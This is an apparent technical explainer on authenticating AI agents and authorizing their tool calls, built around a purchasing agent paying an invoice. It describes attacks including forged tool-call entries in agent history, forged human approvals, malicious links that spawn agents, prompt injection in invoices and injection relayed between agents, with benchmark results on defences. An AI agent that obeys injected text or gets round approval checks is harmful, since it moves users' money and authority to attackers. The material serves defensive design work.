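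Under version 1.0 of the protocol, the publisher can sign the card. Software first puts the card into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and no optional spacing, so that two copies with the same content produce the same bytes. The publisher then signs those bytes in the standard JSON Web Signature format. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature includes its key's ID and an address where a verifier can fetch the key. The client rebuilds the canonical form from the card it received and checks the signature against it.

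Fetching a key from an address in the signature proves little by itself, because an attacker can publish a false card and a matching key together. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from the gateway vendor API7, therefore calls for a trust policy that covers which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do when a signer revokes a key or card. The protocol makes signing optional and only recommends that clients verify a signature when there is one, so an attacker who can replace a card could leave the signature out. The firm can prevent this by refusing unsigned cards from the payments company.

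A verified card shows that a recognized signer approved its contents and that nobody has changed them since. The signature guarantees this even for a card that a client has stored or received through a registry, which a secure connection could not do. But anyone who can read a card can copy it, so presenting one does not prove that the presenter is the agent it describes. When the gateway contacts the payments agent, the signed card supplies the correct address, and the TLS certificate at that address confirms that the gateway has reached it.

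The payments agent's card doesn't identify its callers, so they need to prove their identity separately. *A2A Protocol*, a guide that quotes the specification, reports that servers must authenticate every incoming request using the credentials in its HTTP headers, which may be API keys, OAuth tokens or client certificates. The strength of this check therefore varies between agents, even when all of them have signed cards.

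A card lists the skills that other agents can request, but it does not grant permission to act. If the payments agent's card lists "make bank transfers" as a skill, the firm and the bank still decide whether the agent may use the firm's account. A2A leaves the server to decide separately whether a particular caller may use the skill.

### Programs on the same device

The methods so far depend on a program keeping its key from other programs, which it often can't do on an ordinary desktop computer. Most programs that Priya starts run under her user account and can read many of the same files. If the purchasing agent stores its key in one of those files, a malicious program can copy the key and produce signatures that the gateway cannot distinguish from the agent's.

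The operating system can identify the caller more reliably because it started both programs and carries the messages between them. On Linux, for example, a program that accepts a local connection can get the process number and user account at the other end from the system. The system fills in these details, so the caller cannot forge them. The receiving program can then look up the caller's program file and check it against an approved version. Android separates programs more strictly by normally running each app under its own internal account, and it supplies the caller's account number with calls between apps.

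Checking only the user account does not distinguish two programs that both run as Priya. The system can reuse a process number after the original program ends, so the check must confirm that it is examining the process that made the call. Many agents are scripts that run inside a general interpreter such as Python, so a check of the program file would approve Python itself and, with it, any other Python script on the computer. Packaging the agent as its own signed program solves that problem, but malicious code loaded into the agent's process still has the agent's identity.

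MCP's local servers rely on a simpler relationship, in which the host application starts the server and communicates through its input and output, so other programs have no network address to call. The server runs under the user's account and, as Padilla notes, has access to the user's files. This works for a tool that reads Priya's own documents, but it is weak protection for a bank credential because a different program could start the same server with the same settings.

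NIST warns against running local agents with a user's own account and permissions, because the agent can impersonate the user and the organization can no longer prove which of them performed an action. NIST recommends running such agents within hardened controls and suggests a sandbox that restricts what they can reach. At the firm, a separate account for the purchasing agent would keep its key away from Priya's other programs and let the operating system report the agent's identity separately from hers.

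### How common weak checks are

The two internet surveys of MCP servers give the best independent figures. Of the servers Zhou and colleagues found, 29% used a fixed token or API key, about 30% used OAuth, and the rest had no authentication. About 70% did not use OAuth, well below the figure from Padilla, who searched different sources and audited only some of the 640 servers he confirmed. He also counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine without access controls. About 42% of the servers he confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments rather than established services.

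Using OAuth did not guarantee reliable verification. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers, and flaws connected with clients that cannot store a secret securely affected 85.7%. The work led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The sample explains part of this result. The researchers started with 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration and kept those they could test end to end. They dropped 316 because of strict company access controls, so better-protected servers were more likely to be excluded. The 96.6% figure is good evidence against open registration as deployed, but it is not an estimate for MCP servers in general.

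Agents can also be exposed through their triggers, the outside messages or events that start them. Arrakis Security, a security vendor, reported in October 2026 that 22.9% of agents in data from its own customers had an unsecured trigger. The rate at other firms may be higher or lower. All three sources count missing or faulty checks, but none measures how often somebody has exploited one to impersonate an agent.

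NIST attributes much of the problem to haste, because giving an agent a long-lived key or a person's own login is often the quickest way to get it working. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. Companies can arrange this for their own agents, but it is harder for consumer services, which do not control a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer if the two share a password.

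NIST began its work on agent identity with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper received around 650 responses, according to *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a Biometric Update article on a talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo. Galluzzo said that respondents disagreed about whether agents need new identity standards or extensions of existing ones, and that most favored extensions. In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). Under these principles, as summarized in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have an identity that is separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges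 that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

### Verifying the purchasing agent

The firm can now replace the name in Priya's payment request with evidence of which program sent it. In this example, the purchasing agent runs on Priya's computer as a signed program under its own account, and a small identity service there can query the operating system. The firm has already registered the agent with its authorization server and listed it as an originator at the gateway.

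1. When the agent starts, the identity service checks which process is calling and whether its account and program file match the registered description. It then supplies a certificate that is valid for an hour. The matching secret key stays in the computer's security chip, which accepts signing requests only from the agent's account.
2. The agent obtains an access token whose audience is the gateway.
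3. Priya asks for the payment, and the agent prepares a tool call with the amount of €4,800, the supplier's account and invoice number 1182. It signs the method, the gateway's address, a hash of the body, the token, the time and a one-time number.
4. The gateway checks that the certificate comes from the firm's issuer and has not expired, and that the token is valid, meant for the gateway and issued to the purchasing agent.
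5. It verifies the signature with the key in the certificate, makes sure that all the required parts are present, and compares the signed hash with the body it received. It also rejects an old request or a one-time number that it has already accepted.
6. It looks up the certificate's name in its register and records the purchasing agent as the originator.

MCP's authorization specification covers the token but does not require the signature, so the firm has to add signing to the agent and verification to the gateway. The gateway can then reject the request from the program that used the purchasing agent's name. That program cannot obtain the certificate because the operating system reports a different account and program file for it. The gateway also rejects a copy of an earlier request because it has already accepted that request's number, and if the program raises the amount to €9,800,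 the hash no longer matches.

An attacker could still obtain a valid signature by controlling the agent's process or the operating system, or by injecting text that gets the genuine agent to request a payment.

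## Verifying that a tool call follows from a genuine request

The gateway now has good evidence that the purchasing agent sent the request to pay invoice 1182, but no evidence that Priya asked for the payment. A known agent can deliver a call that no user wanted in at least three ways, and verifying the agent's identity does not stop any of them:

| How the call arises | Why the agent's identity does not expose it | Where a check can help |
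|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies data in the form of a tool call, and the agent's software executes it although the model never produced it | The agent's own software sends and signs the call | In that software, by matching each call to a recorded output of the model |
| A link or web page starts agent activity in the user's name | The user is signed in, and the agent runs under the user's account | Where the instruction enters, by making the user confirm it |
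| The agent follows instructions in text that it reads | The agent, the model's output and the user's session are all genuine | At the tool call, by checking its arguments and where they came from |

An origin check that covers both the instruction and the program sending the request can stop forged calls and malicious links, but not injected instructions.

### Tool calls that no model produced

An agent's runtime is the software that passes messages to the model and executes the tool calls it returns. It keeps a history in which the user's messages, the model's calls and the tools' results are entries in similar formats. Some runtimes have treated any entry formatted as a tool call as if it came from the model. An outsider who can write such an entry can then choose the tool and its arguments. The system prompt and the model's safety training don't prevent this, because the model never runs.

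At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented flaws of this type in products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. The conditions for abuse differed considerably.

The Amazon flaw affected AgentCore, a hosted service for running agents. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), an authenticated user could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the service could then run the named tool without consulting the model. The attacker could reach only the tools the agent's owner had configured. AWS now rejects tool calls in that message, and customers don't need to install anything.

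A similar shortcut remained in Strands, an open-source library that the two researchers say AgentCore's harness is built on. The Hacker News (2026) found it in the library's main Python code on 5 August. The shortcut puts an application at risk only if untrusted callers can submit structured messages or alter the stored history. The researchers reported that AWS considers this the customer's responsibility and changed the documentation instead of the code.

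Google's flaw was in its Agent Development Kit (ADK), which lets developers mark a tool so that each call to it waits for a person's approval. An attacker who could insert events into the session history could forge that approval, according to Google's description in NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026). The software did not check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed approval, or whether the approved arguments matched the original call. Version 2.5.0, released on 16 July, added all three checks. It also closed a second path, in an optional mode for resuming interrupted work, by rejecting tool calls in messages that users write.

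Vercel's flaws were in two packages that connect its software to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agent works in a sandbox and reaches tools on the host machine through a relay. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* explains that the relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Whoever starts a process can choose its command line, so the path was much weaker evidence than the user account and program file that the firm's identity service checks. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed untrusted code already running in the sandbox, such as a malicious dependency. The attack also required Linux and an active session with at least one host tool.

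The relay now accepts a request only if it carries a short-lived, single-use authorization that matches the tool and input in an output the model produced. Version 1.0.29 of the Codex package contains the fix, though the NVD record mistakenly names the OpenCode package. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) describes the same fault in the OpenCode package, which Vercel fixed in version 1.0.28.

Google's confirmation flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, Amazon's 8.6 and Vercel's 6.3. The Hacker News found nothing in the advisories about whether anyone had exploited the flaws in a live system before the fixes.

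### Instructions from links and other agents

In July 2026, Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* disclosed AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents that let one click on a manipulated link create an agent with an employee's access and no approval steps. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, OpenAI had removed the link feature that allowed this on 8 June, four days after Zenity reported the flaw. A safer design lets a link fill in a draft but requires the user to submit it, and prevents any instruction in the link from changing approval settings.

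Prompt injection is harder to stop because the user has started a genuine task. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorization, in which the agent uses the user's authority to act on content from a tool. If the purchasing agent follows an instruction in an invoice, it uses Priya's authority to do what the supplier wrote. A defence can therefore restrict which actions a supplier's text may cause, instead of trying to recognize malicious text.

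Borrowed authority can also pass from one agent to another. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (October 2026) reported that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had found weaknesses at organizations including JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and French government bodies. In an attack using these weaknesses, one agent takes in a malicious instruction and passes it on as a task, and the next agent carries it out because it trusts the sender. Each agent appears to be doing its normal job, so the attack may not be obvious. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, a French account, adds that the entry point is often a minor agent, such as one for translation, with weak filters or none, and that agents trusted any other internal agent by default.

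Authenticating the agents would not help here, because the first agent's signature would be valid and would give the second agent more reason to comply.

The May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting* argues that MCP and A2A each have a security model that assumes the protocol operates alone. An attacker can therefore enter through one protocol and use the trust between agents to reach abilities that only the other offers. Mohiuddin calls this technique "protocol pivoting". Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec disagrees that it is new and considers it a type of prompt injection, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команты через MCP*.

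Vervier seems right about the mechanism, since in each case an agent obeyed text that it should have treated as data. The most serious reported flaw, which scored 8 out of 10 for severity compared with 2.7 for the one at Rapid7, also had a familiar cause. Google's toolkit for connecting agents to databases could follow a redirect to an internal address and send requests there on the attacker's behalf. Google fixed it by restricting the addresses that the toolkit may contact, a standard remedy for web servers.

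The new name is still useful because it draws attention to the handover between agents, where the receiving agent may know which agent sent a task but not where its text came from. Mohiuddin's results come from proof-of-concept attacks, so they show that several unrelated organizations had the weakness, but not how often attackers use it.

### Rejecting tool calls that callers supply

The simplest defence against forged calls is to keep outsiders from writing the agent's history. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* advises developers to build the history from their own application and store it where only that application can write. A Python application that must accept history from elsewhere should remove tool calls from the end until the last message contains none, because removing one message can expose another tool call before it.

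This prevents the runtime from executing a forged call directly, but a forged tool result earlier in the history can still mislead the model. For example, the result could show the purchasing agent an account number that is not in the supplier register. The agent would then produce a genuine tool call based on false information.

Stored approvals need similar protection. Before June 2026, a client of Vercel's AI SDK could send a history containing a call marked as approved, and the server would execute it. Vercel's *ai@6.0.202* describes a fix that makes the server recheck the call's input and whether the tool needs approval. Developers can also set a secret key to make the server verify a signature on the approval. AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError* explains that this check fails if a client invented the approval or someone changed the arguments after signing.

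The firm can combine these measures. The purchasing agent's runtime accepts only plain text from Priya's chat window and keeps its history in storage that other programs cannot change. Each time the model produces a tool call, the runtime records the tool and arguments and lets one matching request through to the gateway. A forged call has no matching record, so the runtime never signs it.

### Binding each call to a signed message

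A record of the model's output shows that the model produced the call, but not who asked for it. Kodathala addresses this in aiAuthZ, a gateway that ties each call to a recent message from an identified user. It runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Each user has a secret key that the gateway also holds, and the check proceeds as follows:

1. The user's software computes a signature over the user's name, the session's identifier, a hash of the message, the time and a nonce, which is a random value for one-time use. The signature is an HMAC, a type of code that requires the same secret key to create and to check.
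2. The gateway verifies the signature. It rejects a message whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds off, by default, or whose nonce it has already accepted.
3. The first valid message binds the session to that user, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in the same session.
4. Each valid message becomes the session's "active message" for a limited time.
5. The agent's runtime must repeat the active message's identifier in every tool call. The gateway looks up who signed that message and applies that person's permissions.

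The gateway applies the permissions of the user who signed the active message, regardless of the text of the conversation. For example, an e-mail in the agent's context that appears to come from the finance director does not change those permissions. A call without a recent user message fails, which would help the firm enforce its rule against unattended requests.

The signing software has to be separate from the agent, or a compromised agent could sign messages as the user. It should also sign only what the user deliberately submits. If it signed any text that appeared in the chat window, a link could fill in a prompt and send it with a valid signature.

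#### What the tests found

Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios against 15 language models. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool, whichever model was used. This result mostly reflects the policy, which denied the dangerous tools to the test user, so the gateway would have blocked any call to them.

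A comparison on nine case studies gives better evidence for the value of the signed message. Kodathala took the cases from an earlier study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents in a live environment. The full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as the owner and used tools the owner could legitimately use, so only verifying the sender could distinguish the attacker's requests from the owner's. Kodathala built the reduced version for the comparison, so the result measures the value of one component and does not rank competing products.

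The most relevant test for invoice 1182 used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Two models made seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes, and the gateway blocked them all. The signed messages did not help, because the injected instructions ran under the user's own identity. A policy that allowed payments only to known payees stopped them. That policy also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, and when there was no attack, the models completed 80% of tasks, down from 100%. No attack had fully succeeded without the gateway either, so on these tasks the drop in completed work was clearer than the gain in security.

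Binding a call to a signed message shows that the user sent the message, but not that the call does what the user meant. An agent following an injected instruction still attaches the active message's identifier to its call, so the gateway finds a valid, recent message from the right person.

The shared key also means the gateway could compute a valid signature itself, so the bank could not treat the signature as independent proof that Priya wrote the message. A private key held only by Priya's software would provide that proof but take more work to manage.

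### Tracking the source of each argument

Labelling text by its source, as in the calendar example, limits what injected text can do within a genuine session. Information-flow control, an established technique, extends each label to anything derived from the labelled text. Before a tool call runs, the system checks the labels on its arguments against rules about which sources may supply those arguments.

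*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes such checks at the point where an agent calls an MCP tool, using tags that declare what each tool can do. It cites a case involving an MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store code. A tool that could read files and another that could publish changes together leaked information from a private repository. A rule that checks each call separately could allow both steps, but a rule against sending private information to a public destination would block the second.

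Language models make labelling difficult because they mix everything in their context. Once the purchasing agent has read an invoice, anything it writes could reflect the invoice's text. The cautious rule is to label all the agent's later output as coming from the supplier, but the firm would then have to block many legitimate payments or relax the rule.

CaMeL, a design from 2025 that Kodathala discusses, avoids much of this problem by deriving an explicit program from the user's request alone. Documents can then supply values for the program but cannot add steps to it. CaMeL also attaches conditions to values to control which tool calls may use them. The design suits a request such as "pay invoice 1182", where the steps are known in advance, better than "do whatever this e-mail asks", where the user has left the steps to the e-mail.

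The labels must come from ordinary code, because an injected instruction could make a model misreport its sources. Kodathala objects that CaMeL enforces its rules within the part of the system that an attacker can influence through the model. A gateway on another machine is better protected, but it depends on the agent's runtime for accurate labels unless it can look up the values itself. Kodathala did not compare the two designs on a common benchmark, so it is unclear how much protection the separate machine adds.

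### An invoice with a different bank account

Suppose invoice 1182 states that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. Priya has not noticed the change and writes "Pay invoice 1182". Her software signs the message. The purchasing agent reads the invoice and produces a call to transfer €4,800 to the new account.

The agent's signature is valid, the runtime has a record of the model's output, and the call repeats the identifier of a message that Priya wrote a minute ago. Her message doesn't mention an account, so the gateway cannot find a contradiction by comparing it with the call. The sources of the arguments do reveal the problem:

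| Argument | Where the agent got it | Permitted source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | Priya's message | The user's message | Accepted |
| Amount | The invoice | The invoice | Accepted |
| Destination account | The invoice | The firm's supplier register | Rejected |

The gateway can also find this problem without labels by comparing the account in the call with the supplier's account in the register. Better still, the tool could accept a supplier number instead of an account number, and the gateway could fill in the account from the register. The invoice's text then cannot change the destination directly, although it might still lead the agent to name the wrong supplier.

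If the supplier really has changed banks, the gateway has stopped a legitimate payment. Someone at the firm should confirm the change using contact details already on file, since an attacker could have altered those on the invoice. They should then update the register before the agent tries again.

The firm can detect an overcharge only by comparing the invoice with the purchase order. If the invoice bills €4,800 for goods priced at €4,300 on the order, the amount is wrong even though it comes from a permitted source.

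## Writing the permission policy and applying it

After the gateway verifies where the request to pay invoice 1182 came from, it compares facts about the request with the rules in the permission policy to determine whether the firm allows the payment.

Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon developed, sorts these facts into four groups. According to its documentation, each query to the policy engine includes a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context (the circumstances). For invoice 1182, these are the purchasing agent, a transfer, the supplier, and details such as the amount and whether Priya is present. The engine applies the rules to these facts and returns Allow or Deny. It doesn't use a language model, so the same facts and rules always give the same answer, and the firm can test a policy before relying on it.

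### Where the attributes come from

Facts of this kind are called attributes. Jiang names five attributes of the originator that an admission point can use. A rule is only as reliable as the source of the attributes it reads:

| Attribute | Example | Best source | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The purchasing agent's registered name | The gateway's register, looked up from the verified certificate | Someone steals the key or takes over the agent's process |
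| Class | Application, operating-system component or agent | The same register | An administrator enters the wrong class |
| Execution context | Foreground, unattended, scheduled or delegated background | The identity service on Priya's computer | Priya leaves her session unlocked, and the service reports her as present |
| Attested state | Hashes of the approved software | A record signed by the security chip | An old record hides a later change |
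| Local risk signals | Three refused requests in ten minutes | The gateway's own records | The originator slows down or spreads its requests over several identities |

The first three are easy to forge if the gateway reads them from fields the agent fills in. The firm's ban on unattended payments depends on execution context, so the identity service should sign this value together with a hash of the request. This prevents the agent from attaching an old "foreground" report to a new payment. The draft includes execution context only where it is available, so the rules must also cover requests without it.

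The permission check can take the amount from the agent's signed request, but it should take the supplier's status from the firm's own register.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Surapani and colleagues describe several ways to turn such facts into permissions. Role-based control assigns permissions to roles, so the firm could create a "payer" role and give it to the purchasing agent. A short list of roles is easy to review, but a role alone does not distinguish a payment of €4,800 from one of €12,000, or an attended run from an unattended one. To treat these cases differently, the firm would need a new role for each combination of payment size and attendance.

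Attribute-based control evaluates properties of the originator, the target, the action and the environment, so a single condition can set the €10,000 limit. Relationship-based control depends on links such as ownership or membership. It could let an agent pay a supplier only if the person it works for belongs to the department that holds the contract. If Priya changes departments, the agent's permissions change once someone updates the staff records, and nobody has to edit a rule. Many policies combine the three approaches, and the firm's policy below uses list membership and attributes.

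### Broad scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

The bank also needs to know what the firm has allowed. A broad OAuth scope may be enough for looking up exchange rates, but a scope for transfers covers every amount and every account.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, replace or supplement the scope with a structured description of the access. For invoice 1182, the description could include "transfer" as the action, the bank's transfer service as the location, the amount of €4,800, the currency and the supplier's account. The bank can then compare each field with the request it receives and refuse a transfer of €9,800 or one to another account. Jiang uses the same format to record the gateway's admission decision.

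The added detail requires more coordination between the firm and the bank. Each description has a type that determines its fields, and the two must agree on what their type means because the extension sets up no central registry. The format also does not help anyone decide what to put in the fields. Surapani and colleagues consider this the unsolved part, because a task described in ordinary language rarely includes its limits. For example, "Pay invoice 1182" contains neither an amount nor an account.

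### The firm's policy in Cedar

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows how the language applies to agents' tool calls. In its example, a rule lets a user named John process refunds, with the username taken from the OAuth token and the amount from the tool's input. The firm's policy can follow the same pattern:

```
@id("pay-registered-suppliers")
permit (
    principal == Agent::"purchasing-agent",
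    action == Action::"transfer",
    resource in SupplierList::"registered"
)
when {
    context.currency == "EUR" &&
    context.amountCents > 0 &&
    context.amountCents <= 1000000
};

@id("user-must-be-present")
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"transfer",
    resource
)
unless {
    context has executionContext &&
    context.executionContext == "foreground"
};
```

The permit rule allows the purchasing agent to request transfers of up to €10,000 to suppliers on the register, with the limit expressed in cents. It includes a currency condition because 10,000 units of another currency could be worth much more. The forbid rule blocks transfers from every originator unless there is positive evidence that a user is present.

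Four requests produce these results:

| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4,800 to a registered supplier, Priya present | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Allow | pay-registered-suppliers |
| The same payment from an unattended run | Satisfied | Satisfied | Deny | user-must-be-present |
| €12,000 to a registered supplier, Priya present | Not satisfied, because of the amount | Not satisfied | Deny | None |
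| €4,800 to an unregistered supplier, Priya present | Not satisfied, because of the supplier | Not satisfied | Deny | None |

"Allow" in the first row means the agent may ask for this payment. The gateway still needs Priya's consent, which the firm requires for payments above €1,000.

Even rules this short need tests at their limits. The AWS example requires refunds to be "$500 or less", but its rule only allows amounts under 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. That error is harmless, but the opposite mistake would let through a payment the firm meant to stop.

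### Conflicting rules and missing attributes

The unattended payment satisfies both rules, and Cedar denies it because any satisfied forbid rule results in Deny. If no forbid rule is satisfied, one satisfied permit rule is enough for Allow. If no rule of either kind is satisfied, the result is also Deny. This is called default denial, and it blocks actions that nobody thought about.

Because of this order, a limit inside a permit rule, such as the €10,000 condition, restricts only that rule. If a colleague later added a rule that let all finance agents transfer up to €50,000, and the purchasing agent was on the list of finance agents, the €12,000 payment would go through. A forbid rule for transfers above €10,000 would stop it no matter which permit rules were added.

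A forbid rule would also make the records more informative. Cedar returns the names of the rules that determined a decision, but the list is empty after a default denial. The €12,000 payment and the payment to the unregistered supplier therefore look the same in the response, even though the first may need a manager's attention and the second may need a check of the register.

A missing attribute can cause Cedar to allow a request that a rule was meant to forbid. Suppose the firm had written its forbid rule to apply when the execution context equals "unattended", and the identity service failed to supply a value. The comparison would produce an error, and Cedar skips any rule that produces one. Only the permit rule would remain, so Cedar would allow a payment that may well be unattended. An error in a permit rule is much safer because it can only remove a permission.

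Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any rule fails. They rejected the idea because one faulty rule added to 100 working ones could then shut down an entire application. Skipping is the only error mode in version 4.11.0 of Cedar's core library, so the firm has to handle the problem itself:

- **Test that the attribute exists.** The forbid rule above does this with "has", a technique that the blog One Cloud Please demonstrates.
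- **Name the acceptable value.** The rule requires "foreground" instead of excluding "unattended". A scheduled run at night, when nobody is present, therefore fails too.
- **Check the response for errors.** One Cloud Please suggests that developers may want to override an Allow if the engine reports any. That is reasonable for payments, where a wrong refusal usually costs less than a wrong transfer.
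- **Validate the rules in advance.** Cedar's security guide covers checking rules against a schema, which describes the attributes a request can contain. The check can flag a rule that reads an optional attribute without testing for it.

### Who writes the rules

The firm's administrators can write these rules by hand because the purchasing agent has a narrow, predictable job. They can review every line, and no text in an invoice can change the policy. Rules for a general assistant are harder to write because the permissions it needs depend on the user's request. It needs to send e-mail when the user wants a report sent to a colleague, but not when the user wants an inbox summarized.

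Zhou and Zhang describe several ways to reduce the manual work. Some systems extract rules from policy documents, some derive them from the current task, and others predict what the user would permit. Most of these systems use a language model, and the resulting rules are correct only if they preserve the restrictions people intended.

#### Rules derived from the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a new policy for each task, while ordinary code enforces it:

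1. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model receives the user's request and the list of tools. It writes rules about which tools may run and with which arguments.
2. The code checks each tool call. Forbid rules take effect before allow rules, and the code blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After a tool has run, the model decides whether the policy might need an update. It does not see the tool's result at this stage, so text in the result cannot influence that decision.
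4. If an update seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. A solver, which is a program that tests whether logical conditions can be true together, looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and an expansion otherwise. An expansion takes effect only if a person approves it or a setting chosen in advance allows it.

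For "Pay invoice 1182", the first policy might allow the purchasing agent to read the invoice and request a transfer of any amount to that supplier. Once the agent has read the invoice, the model can reduce the permitted amount to €4,800 without approval. If text in the invoice leads the model to add permission to send e-mail, the solver reports an expansion. But the solver compares only sets of calls and does not check whether a narrower policy is a good one. If the first policy had allowed transfers to any account, a forged invoice could cause the model to narrow it to the attacker's account, and nobody would have to approve the change.

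This method reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Kodathala also used, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. On both, agents completed legitimate tasks about as often as they did without it. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

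The policy written before the agent read anything reduced successful attacks to 2.5% by itself, which was most of the gain. This makes the method a better fit for tasks like Priya's, where the request already determines most of the steps. The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both as the agent and to write the policies, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

Some attacks remain possible because they need no extra permission. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options. A genuine supplier who inflates an invoice is a similar case, because the agent still calls the right tool and pays the right account.

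Organizations can place fixed rules above the task's own. The code applies the fixed rules first and uses the task's rules only if no fixed rule matches. A fixed rule that allows transfers of up to €10,000 does not match a transfer of €12,000, so the task's rules could still allow it. Shi and colleagues' procedure therefore does not support their conclusion that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed rules do. Only explicit prohibitions are certain to hold, so here too the firm should write its limit as a prohibition.

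#### Attributes inferred by a model

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, keep the rules fixed and use a language model to supply some of the facts. For each proposed tool call, the model answers five questions by choosing from a short list of values:

| Question | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | True, false |
| How clear is the user's goal? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
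| How risky is the action? | High, low |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as support, not at all |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | Aligned, misaligned |

The engine then checks the answers against nine rules in order and applies the first one that matches. It denies a call if the user wanted no action, if the goal is incomprehensible, or if the tool or its arguments do not fit the request. It also denies high-risk calls when the goal is ambiguous or the tool is not essential. It allows any remaining call that is low-risk or whose tool is clearly needed, and denies the rest.

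In an example from Ma and colleagues, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but her transaction history contains a note with instructions to pay Eve instead. A rule about the tool alone cannot distinguish the two payments, because Alice's request requires sending money. The engine blocks the payment to Eve because the recipient does not fit the request, and it returns the reason to the agent, which can then pay Bob.

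Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, an extension with more open-ended tasks. With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the attack success rate from 26.5% to zero, but the agent's task completion rate also fell, from 62.4% to 50.1%. With CaMeL, which derives a program from the user's request, the agent completed 42.2% of tasks. With MiniMax-M2.7, no malicious call ran under MetaPermit, and the completion rate fell from 62.8% to 53.9%.

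These averages don't show the large loss on open-ended work. In AgentDyn's shopping tasks, MetaPermit reduced the completion rate with Qwen3-235B from 45.1% to 9.3%. CaMeL completed none of those tasks.

The same call can also get different answers. Ma and colleagues ran each of 50 queries 20 times with identical inputs. All five inferred values stayed the same for only 6% of the queries. The fixed rules removed part of this variation, so the final decision was the same every time for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% when a model decided directly. More than half of the queries still received both Allow and Deny. On average, the more common decision accounted for 90% of the runs.

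Ma and colleagues argue that retrieved text cannot affect the first two attributes because these depend only on the user's request. But in the version they tested, one prompt contains both the request and earlier tool results, and the model returns all five values together. When they used inserted text to tell the model which values would lead to approval, those two attributes changed from a blocking to a permissive value in 2.1% and 1.1% of calls. The engine still blocked all 95 malicious calls in that test, mainly because the arguments did not fit the request.

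MetaPermit cannot replace the firm's rules, because none of its five questions concerns the size of a payment or the supplier register. If Priya clearly asks for a transfer of €12,000, the engine allows it because the tool serves her goal and the arguments fit. The firm could keep its Cedar rules to set the limits and use the inferred attributes only as an additional reason to stop a payment. Variation in the answers could then block a legitimate payment but could never override a prohibition.

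### Three payments that pass separately

The rules so far check each request separately. Suppose the firm also wants its agents to send no more than €10,000 a day to any one supplier. After the gateway refuses the €12,000 payment, the purchasing agent requests three payments of €4,000 on the same day. Each is below €10,000, goes to a registered supplier and comes from an attended session, so the engine allows all three and the supplier receives €12,000. The agent may simply have found another way to complete its task, without any malicious intent.

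Surapani and colleagues identify limits across several actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. The arithmetic is easy, but the gateway has to remember earlier payments. It can keep a daily total for each supplier, add the proposed payment and pass the sum to Cedar as another attribute:

```
@id("daily-supplier-limit")
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"transfer",
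    resource
)
unless {
    context has supplierTotalCents &&
    context.supplierTotalCents <= 1000000
};
```

The running totals after the three payments are €4,000, €8,000 and €12,000, so the engine denies the third. This works only if the gateway handles the requests one at a time. If all three arrive at once and each check starts from a total of zero, each calculates €4,000 and passes. The gateway must therefore check the limit and reserve the amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. It releases the reservation if the bank refuses the payment. If the bank doesn't answer, the gateway should keep the reservation until it can confirm the outcome.

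### How Agent Control Protocol uses history

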